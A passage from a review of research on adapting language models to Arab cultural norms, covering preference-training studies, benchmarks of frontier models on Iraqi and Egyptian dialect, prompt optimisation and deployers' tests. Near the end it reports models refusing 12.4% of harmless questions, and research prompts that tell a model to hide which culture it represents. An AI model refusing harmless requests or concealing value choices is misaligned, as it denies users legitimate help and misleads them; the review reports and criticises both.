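| ARABPREF and CARE, KTO | 3.37 | 3.85 | 4.32 | 4.19 | 3.86 | 3.52 |
| ARABPREF and CARE, SFT | 3.36 | 4.12 | 3.94 | 4.36 | 4.42 | 4.50 |

ARABPREF raised every score, though Jais barely improved in English with KTO. No method was best for all the models. In Arabic, Llama did best with DPO, Qwen with KTO and Jais with SFT.

ARABPREF had an advantage over CARE and Palm in this comparison because Liang and colleagues made its training pairs and the test questions from the same kinds of source and in the same style, although the two sets covered different combinations of country and topic.

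Gains were smaller on a hard multiple-choice test, where one wrong option describes the opposite behaviour and the other two usually describe what people do in other Arab countries. Training on ARABPREF and CARE with DPO raised Qwen's accuracy from 63.3% to 68.6% in English, but only from 57.6% to 58.7% in Arabic, or about 11 more correct answers out of 992. Jais rose from 39.4% to 43.1% in Arabic, and to 45.6% with CARE alone. But the paper elsewhere reports 49.2% in Arabic for the untrained Jais, and against that baseline both results would be losses. A model may therefore learn to write more suitable-sounding advice without getting much better at distinguishing between Arab countries' norms.

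Liang and colleagues did not report results by country, so it is unclear whether Egypt, with 1,219 training pairs in each language, benefited more than Mauritania, with 417.

They did compare training languages, using DPO to train the models and the average of the three scores to evaluate them. All three models did slightly better in Arabic after training on only the English pairs than after training on only the Arabic ones. Qwen scored 4.10 with the English pairs and 3.96 with the Arabic ones. The Arabic pairs were translations of the English ones, so this doesn't show that examples originally written in Arabic would be less useful.

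### How reliable is GPT-4o as a judge?

Native speakers from five Arab countries rated a sample of the same answers. For cultural appropriateness, the rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.67 in Arabic and 0.71 in English, lower than for general quality or literacy. GPT-4o gave nearly identical scores when Liang and colleagues repeated the ratings, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

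The scores for cultural appropriateness and general quality nearly always rose and fell together, so some of the apparent cultural gain may come from better answers overall. GPT-4o's judgments of Jais in Arabic were also inconsistent. It gave the version trained with DPO on both datasets a much higher cultural score than the version trained on CARE alone (4.28 compared with 3.36), but when it compared their answers directly, it chose the CARE-only version more often (49.6% of the time compared with 42.6%).

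### Cultural examples or just more training?

Guo and colleagues compared CARE with general preference data, which rewards answers for being truthful, honest and helpful. They used DPO to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o then scored, from 1 to 10, the models' answers to 150 questions per culture.

On Arab culture, CARE raised the four models' scores by an average of 0.45 points. An Arabic translation of UltraFeedback, a general dataset, raised them by 0.34, though it had about three times as many pairs. Much of the Arabic gain therefore didn't require cultural examples. Cultural examples mattered more for Chinese culture, where CARE raised scores by 0.48 points and UltraFeedback by less than 0.1.

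Preference training again worked better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For Gemma 2 9B, SFT on CARE raised the Arab score from 5.33 to 5.46, while DPO raised it to 5.85 and KTO to 6.39.

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that already have some knowledge of a culture but does little for those without it. Mistral 7B fits this conclusion, as it began with the lowest scores and improved little. Llama 3.1 8B fits it less well, because it began well below Gemma and Qwen on both Chinese and Arab culture but gained more than either model.

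The Japanese results give stronger support. CARE raised Llama's score on Japanese culture from 2.63 to only 3.11. A version of Llama that other developers had already trained further on Japanese text and instructions scored 5.69, and adding CARE raised that to 6.01, above the 5.82 of the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For a model that lacks basic knowledge of a culture, more text in the language can therefore help far more than a few hundred preference pairs.

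### What the training cost

The clearest loss was in Qwen's Arabic. After SFT on ARABPREF and CARE, its literacy score fell from 3.98 to 2.60, below the scoring guide's level for text that is understandable despite noticeable errors. KTO on the same data raised the score to 4.51, so the drop came from the method or its settings, not from the examples alone.

Training on Palm lowered multiple-choice accuracy for both models tested. Jais fell from 49.6% to 40.4% in English and from 39.4% to 37.1% in Arabic, while Qwen lost less than one percentage point in each language. Palm's answers are free text, and imitating them may have made Jais worse at choosing from listed options, but Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

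Models can learn local norms without losing general ability. Guo and colleagues report that training on CARE did not harm performance on general language tests. It also improved most of the models' results on two other tests of cultural and regional knowledge, except on the Arabic part of one of them, Include. An improvement on one set of questions about Arab life may therefore not carry over to another.

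The choice of cultures in the training data also matters. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama only on questions about foreign cultures, its answers about Chinese and Arab culture got worse. An equal mix of local and foreign questions worked better than the same total number of local questions alone. This suggests that an Arabic service need not restrict its training examples to Arab culture.

Stereotyping is harder to assess. Each ARABPREF pair presents one behaviour as preferred in a whole country, which could teach a model to ignore differences between cities, generations or families. GPT-4o's cultural score was supposed to penalise stereotypes, but Liang and colleagues did not report stereotyping separately. CARE's answers allow for disagreement, for example by saying that some Chinese people like stinky tofu and many don't. However, Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial subjects,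 on which people within a country differ most.

Gains in Modern Standard Arabic may not extend to dialects either. ARABPREF contains no dialectal Arabic, and Liang and colleagues used only the Modern Standard Arabic part of Palm.

### Do Arabic-centred models beat general ones?

The best evidence for Arabic-centred models comes from a competition that Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues (2025) organised and described in *PalmX 2025*. Teams submitted models of up to 13 billion parameters, which answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions on Arab culture and 1,000 on Islamic culture without looking anything up. The table shows the best entry based on each main model. NileChat, Fanar and ALLaM are Arabic-centred, and Qwen is a general family.

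| Model | Arab culture | Islamic culture |
|---|---|---|
| NileChat 3B, no further training | 67.55% | 75.12% |
| NileChat 3B, trained for the task | 72.15% | – |
| Fanar 9B, trained for the task | 71.45% | – |
| ALLaM 7B, trained for the task | – | 84.22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained for the task | 67.55% | 74.13% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, trained for the task | 65.90% | 70.83% |

Arabic-centred models took the first six places on Arab culture and the first three on Islamic culture. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen only matched NileChat, a model less than half its size, without that training on Arab culture. Alwajih and colleagues suggest that scores were higher on Islamic culture because those questions more often have settled answers in canonical sources.

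Each team chose its own training data and methods, so the comparison wasn't controlled. Most of the questions on Arab culture came from Palm's training data, which some models may already have been trained on. The top four teams on the culture questions scored within a percentage point of each other, so their order means little.

Being Arabic-centred doesn't guarantee an advantage. On the ARABPREF multiple-choice test, the untrained Jais 7B scored well below the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 in both languages. Larger general models did much better still:

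| Model | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.3% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| Jais 13B | – | 55.3% |

All the general models in the table did better in English than in Arabic, even though the questions were about Arab countries. Liang and colleagues did not test NileChat, Fanar or ALLaM, and the PalmX size limit excluded the largest general models. These studies show that a small, well-built Arabic-centred model can beat a small general one, but not how the best Arabic-centred models compare with the most capable general ones.

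### Where frontier models fail

The strongest general models still make many mistakes when questions depend on local usage. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, had native speakers write 70 prompts in Egyptian Arabic and 33 in Iraqi Arabic. In July 2026 they published the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4.3. Native-speaking experts awarded points for required content and deducted points for errors:

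score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / maximum points

A score can therefore be negative. One prompt asked what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. The answers are everyday words based on the notes' colours, red and green. Muse Spark instead gave names for other sums of money and attributed the naming to inflation after 2003. It earned no points out of 37 and lost 26, for a score of −70.3%.

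| Model | Iraqi, culture | Iraqi, language | Egyptian, culture | Egyptian, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 32.5% | 66.8% | 95.2% |
| Muse Spark | −23.2% | −22.7% | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | −9.4% | −7.9% | 19.3% | 8.4% |

Gemini led in every column. Grok's most common failure on the Iraqi prompts was leaving out the required answer. Muse Spark was the best of the three at finding the right dialect word, but it often lost points by adding invented origins or claims about usage. This scoring method favours short answers because each extra sentence can add an error.

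The scores probably understate how well the models handle ordinary questions, because Abdoli and colleagues revised or dropped any prompt that a model answered perfectly in a trial. Models may well know less about Iraq than about Egypt, but much of the measured gap could come from the grading. Only one expert graded each answer, and the Egyptian experts were more lenient. The experts recorded customs or terms assigned to the wrong place about 117 times as often in the Iraqi answers as in the Egyptian ones, but invented facts, which leave less room for leniency, were only 1.7 times as frequent.

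The study also tested five AI judges on the same answers. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, and its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The other four gave scores that were too high on average, and all five were less accurate on cultural prompts than on linguistic ones. Their task was easier than GPT-4o's in the training studies, because they received a list of the errors an expert had found in each answer. Without that list, a judge would probably miss more errors.

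Abdoli and colleagues tested no Arabic-centred models, but they cite a study of India by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that regional models matched local norms no better than global models did.

### Letting software write the prompt

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and search for a better instruction. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on five open-weight models, using the ten survey questions and cultural map from Tao and colleagues' study. When the prompt named no country, all five models fell close together on the self-expression side of the map, as OpenAI's models had in that study.

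The search used a software tool called DSPy. One language model proposed different wordings for the instruction to answer as a citizen of a given country. The model under test then answered the ten questions for a set of training countries under each wording. DSPy kept the wording that produced answers closest, on average, to those of real people. Eren and colleagues then tested that wording on countries not used in the search.

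The best set-up, which used the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model to propose wordings, worked better than just naming the country for every model except Llama 3.3. Other set-ups often helped little or not at all, though all of them improved Llama 4.

With an optimised prompt, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan's position on the map, but only 0.14 units closer to that of the United States, which it was already nearer to. Both figures are measured from a prompt that names no country, so they include the effect of naming one. In Tao and colleagues' study, naming the country was enough to move GPT-4o 3.74 units closer to Jordan, so the optimised wording may have added little.

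This approach doesn't risk damaging a model's Arabic, since it leaves the weights unchanged. But while the average match improved, the match for some countries got worse. The search also used the same ten questions as the final test, all in English and with fixed options. An instruction that places Jordan correctly on the map may not improve a model's advice to a Jordanian user. The model's free writing needs checking too, because naming a country can make stories more stereotyped, as noted earlier.

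## What do the findings mean for services offered in many languages?

A company that offers one model in many languages has to decide whose norms apply to which questions, then check whether the model follows them. Translation alone may not give every user equally suitable answers. Matching each country's survey averages isn't a safe rule either, because many people don't hold the average view and some common views conflict with other people's rights.

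### How AI suggestions changed Indian participants' writing

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) examined how writing with a model affects people, whereas most research on cultural bias examines what models write. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The rest wrote without help. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

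The instructions to GPT-4o didn't mention a country. For Indian participants, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions, and American participants accepted 19%. Suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is higher for texts closer in meaning. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing toward unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. The results are also less certain than the published p-values imply, because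 the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people as independent.

A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of the texts written without suggestions but only 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than the 55% it would score by always guessing "Indian". The emails had little to do with food or festivals, so most of the difference that disappeared was probably in phrasing. The new phrasing may be generic rather than American, since the most common suggestions included stock phrases such as "finds you well".

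Writing done with suggestions also had less cultural detail. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions often described religious rituals, such as worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those who had suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. It is less clear that suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians without suggestions and 5 of the 36 with them, which is nearly the same share.

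Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the suggestions benefited Americans more, but the evidence for this is weaker. Writing time fell by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Indians gained less speed per accepted suggestion, but this may be because they accepted more suggestions, and each extra one probably helps less.

The participants wrote in English, so the experiment doesn't show how Arabic suggestions would affect people writing in Arabic. The review *AI tools in Arab University English classrooms* (2026) reports gains in writing, vocabulary and confidence, but most of its evidence comes from people's perceptions and little from controlled studies.

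A service can't treat users' satisfaction as proof that its answers suit them. *God says we are right!* (2026) reports that Muslim participants said they distrusted AI for religious guidance, yet preferred its answers to Islamic questions when they didn't know who had written them. The AI answers had serious faults that the participants often failed to notice.

### Following the user's society

One argument for matching the user's society is that users are now treated unequally. Arif and colleagues point out that people outside the English-speaking world have to supply context that others don't need. They are also less protected when that context is wrong, since the models resisted false norms stated in a prompt 8.0 to 16.6 percentage points more often for English-speaking countries than for others.

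It isn't always obvious which society's laws or customs a user needs. Suppose an Iraqi woman living in Berlin writes to an assistant in Arabic. If she asks about her lease, she needs German law. If she asks what to take to a German colleague's dinner, German customs apply, but for a condolence visit to an Iraqi family she probably wants Iraqi ones. She writes in Arabic in all three cases, so her language doesn't show which she needs, and her location shows only which law applies.

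Religious minorities have a similar problem. A Christian in Egypt who asks how to prepare for a fast may mean Lent, not Ramadan, so an assistant that assumes Egyptian users are Muslim could give the wrong advice. Other users may not want a religious answer. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* warns developers against assuming that people throughout the Arab world are very interested in religious topics.

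A model's advice can also reflect a stereotype of a society rather than the values its people report. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with World Values Survey answers on a scale of individualism. The advice was more individualist than the survey answers by 1.85 points for Nigeria, 0.82 for India and 0.68 for Germany, but more collectivist by 0.43 points for Japan. Japanese respondents are fairly individualist in the survey, so the models may have learned an older image of Japan. The gap for Germany suggests that the models' default is not simply a copy of Western opinion.

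### Applying one standard everywhere

A single standard can protect people from the majority around them. Suppose a woman asks whether her husband is entitled to know where she is at all times. In some countries, an assistant that matched the survey average would tell her that he is, although she may be asking because she disagrees. An assistant can describe the law and what people around her expect without endorsing that expectation.

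The argument for applying the same standard everywhere works only if that standard is written down and open to criticism, as a human rights charter is. Otherwise, the standard is whatever the model answers by default.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (*Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, 2025) tested whether less Western models are more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. They put World Values Survey questions to five models and, for each model, ranked countries by how closely its answers matched those of people there. They then used Kendall's tau to compare each model's ranking with a ranking of the countries on each of the five WEIRD characteristics.

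To assess human rights, they used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM to check whether each answer violated any article of four charters, and counted a violation when at least two of the three models flagged one. These verdicts matched human ones for 91% of a sample of 150 answers. In the table, the WEIRD column shows the average of the five tau coefficients, and the other columns show the share of answers with a violation.

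| Model | WEIRD | Universal Declaration | Arab Charter | ASEAN Declaration | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 10.8% | 13.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues' results show that GPT-4 did best, but not that human rights violations generally increase as models become less Western. The researchers conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That matches the comparison with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, where BLOOM's violation rate was 3.7 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 2.1 points higher. But Qwen did almost exactly as well as GPT-3.5, and better than Llama 3, which is about as WEIRD as the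 two GPT models. BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under the Arab Charter, and both BLOOM and Qwen had fewer under the ASEAN (Southeast Asian) declaration.

GPT-4 was also one of the judges, which may have helped its score. Some answers counted as violations describe what happens rather than give an opinion about rights. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

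Some questions, however, do involve this trade-off. When asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 answered "never". So did 91% of New Zealanders, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Training a model to match Tajik answers to this question would make it worse by the standards of any of the four charters.

On other questions, such as confidence in the police, there is little conflict between reflecting local views and protecting people's rights. GPT-3.5's answer was "quite a lot" of confidence, which 60% of Germans also chose. Only 31% of Libyans chose it, and 48% had little or no confidence. Giving Libyans the German answer could be bad advice.

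Western-leaning answers don't reliably protect women either. GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is, and that avoiding pregnancy is the woman's responsibility. A reasonable approach is to set explicit rules for questions that involve rights and let other answers vary with the setting. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on written human rights principles, but expect this to resolve the tension only partly.

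### Asking the user or offering several answers

When the right answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, an assistant can ask. The woman in Berlin could answer "Is the dinner with a German or an Iraqi family?" in a few seconds, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess from her language. Asking makes less sense when the stakes are low or the answer hardly varies, and an autocomplete tool has no natural place to ask a question.

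Some questions have several legitimate answers even within one community. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual companions for Muslims, includes sample rules for such cases. Under these rules, where scholars genuinely disagree, the assistant must not give a definitive ruling and must instead acknowledge the disagreement and refer the person to a qualified scholar.

Developers can also generate answers from several perspectives. *Toward Inclusive Educational AI* (2025) gives different models different cultural roles, including an "Islamic Agent" that refers to the Quran, the Hadith and scholars such as Al-Ghazali. This shows the range of views, but one agent speaking for Islam can hide the disagreements that assistants should acknowledge according to *JaleesBench*. Users may also find it hard to choose between several fluent answers if they can't tell which ones contain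 errors.

Asking users about their religion or origin also creates sensitive records. *Muslim* (2026) describes an Arabic voice assistant for Islamic knowledge that links usage data to an internal identifier instead of an email address, because a leaked record could expose someone's private religious questions. A service can often avoid creating such records by asking about the occasion instead of the person, as in the dinner example.

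### A test that deployers can run

Before launching an assistant in Egypt, for example, a company could write every test question in both English and Arabic, each with and without a mention of Egypt. *The Alignment Veto* used a larger version of this design with 26 models and 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It named the culture in two ways, by telling the model to imagine being a person of that nationality and by asking how an average person of that nationality would respond.

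The test needs three kinds of material:

- Values: survey questions that Egyptians have already answered, so that the company can compare percentages.
- Knowledge: questions written by Egyptians. Ousidhoum and colleagues reuse the same English questions for several regions with different answer options, which makes it harder for a model to succeed with a memorised answer.
- Writing: ordinary requests, such as a wedding invitation or advice on a family quarrel, which Egyptians rate without knowing which version of the prompt produced the answer.

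Testing with multiple-choice questions alone could miss most of the problem. Arif and colleagues prompted three models without naming a country. In multiple choice, two of them favoured English-speaking countries by 8 and 11 percentage points, and the third didn't favour them at all. In free writing, all three favoured them by more than 20 points.

The company should also vary the wording of the prompts it tests. Asseri and Asseri found that JEV tilted toward its American personas in 15 of 16 combinations of request set-up and language. The exception was an Arabic prompt that described the respondent in the third person. It put the default about midway between the two sets of personas, so a company that tested only that wording would have missed the tilt.

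Arabic questions should include Egyptian dialect as well as Modern Standard Arabic. Running the same questions for Saudi Arabia would show whether the model distinguishes it from Egypt or gives one "Arab" answer to both. The raters should include women, Christians and people from outside Cairo.

Suppose the model gives a suitable answer to these percentages of 500 questions (the numbers are invented):

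| | No country named | Egypt named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 79% |
| Arabic | 53% | 70% |

Naming Egypt in the prompt adds 35 points in English and 17 in Arabic. Switching to Arabic adds 9 points when the prompt doesn't name the country but subtracts 9 when it does. With 500 questions, chance could explain a difference of up to about 6 points, so all four differences are probably real. The model seems to have learned a good deal about Egypt but often doesn't use it unless the prompt names the country. Arabic helps by hinting at the country, but once the prompt names Egypt, the model's weaker Arabic lowers its score.

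The company could therefore name Egypt in the instructions it places before every conversation, let users change that setting, and look for a model with better Arabic. Other patterns suggest other remedies:

| Result | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the country helps a lot in both languages | The model has the knowledge but doesn't use it by default | Add context to the instructions, or ask the user |
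| Arabic works best, even with the country named | The model learned local facts mainly from Arabic text | Keep questions in Arabic instead of translating them into English |
| Answers are good in English but poor in Arabic with the country named | Weak Arabic or a bad translation | Check the translation, then improve the model's Arabic or change models |
| All four versions do badly | Missing or false knowledge | Supply checked local sources, or train on locally written examples |
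| Quiz answers are good but writing is poor | The model doesn't apply what it has learned | Train on examples of suitable behaviour and review its writing |
| Average answers are right but nearly identical for everyone | Stereotyping | Use less national framing and offer alternatives |

Some results will stay poor whatever the prompt, as Eren and colleagues found for certain combinations of model and country.

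Refusals need to be counted separately from the accuracy of answers. In *The Alignment Veto*, instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions, on subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of harmless ones. The models often refused 11 of the 29 sensitive questions but answered them fairly accurately when they did respond. Asking how an average person would answer got responses to some of these. Answers for Palestine were the most accurate, but the refusal rate was also the highest, at 35.2%, so a test that scored only the answers would make the service look better than it is.

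The models readily answered another nine questions, mostly about gender equality, but their answers did not match the survey. According to *The Alignment Veto*, only training on data from the region is likely to change this. But a human rights standard may require a mismatch on gender equality, so the company should decide which value questions it wants the model to match the survey on before it looks at the scores. It can still expect the model to describe Egyptian opinion accurately when asked.

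A final check is to put a false claim about a local custom into the prompt and see whether the model corrects it. If it doesn't, adding context could make the service worse when the context contains mistakes.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's policy on adapting its models to different countries, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), states that its systems should respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. In ChatGPT, localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must disclose what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI is testing a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia.

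These commitments build on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which contextual cues can override without an explicit request. Apart from legal compliance, localization in ChatGPT can't override anything above that level. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require companies that build services on its models to follow the same principle, so those companies make many of the decisions about local norms.

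In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five core values, as explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update adds defaults on following relevant social norms and a section on using context to understand what people want. Both could help the woman in Berlin, provided the model works out which norms are relevant. A rule about keeping facts constant helps less with her dinner invitation, because the right advice depends on the host.

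In the Arab world, the developer of *Muslim* has taken a cautious approach to religious questions. The assistant should decline or hedge on subjects its source material doesn't cover, instead of answering confidently from what the model learned in training. This reduces invented rulings but leaves some questions unanswered.

*FanarGuard* (2025), a moderation filter for Arabic language models, takes a broader view of Arab norms. It uses one prompt to request answers that respect Islamic, Christian and Jewish principles, family values and the differences between Arab communities, and a parallel prompt to request answers that respect Western liberal values, including individual rights and gender equality. These are research prompts, not rules for a public service, but listing gender equality only on the Western side is questionable. Both prompts also include an instruction not to mention which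 culture the model is representing. If a deployed assistant followed that instruction, users could not easily tell that someone had chosen a set of values for them.
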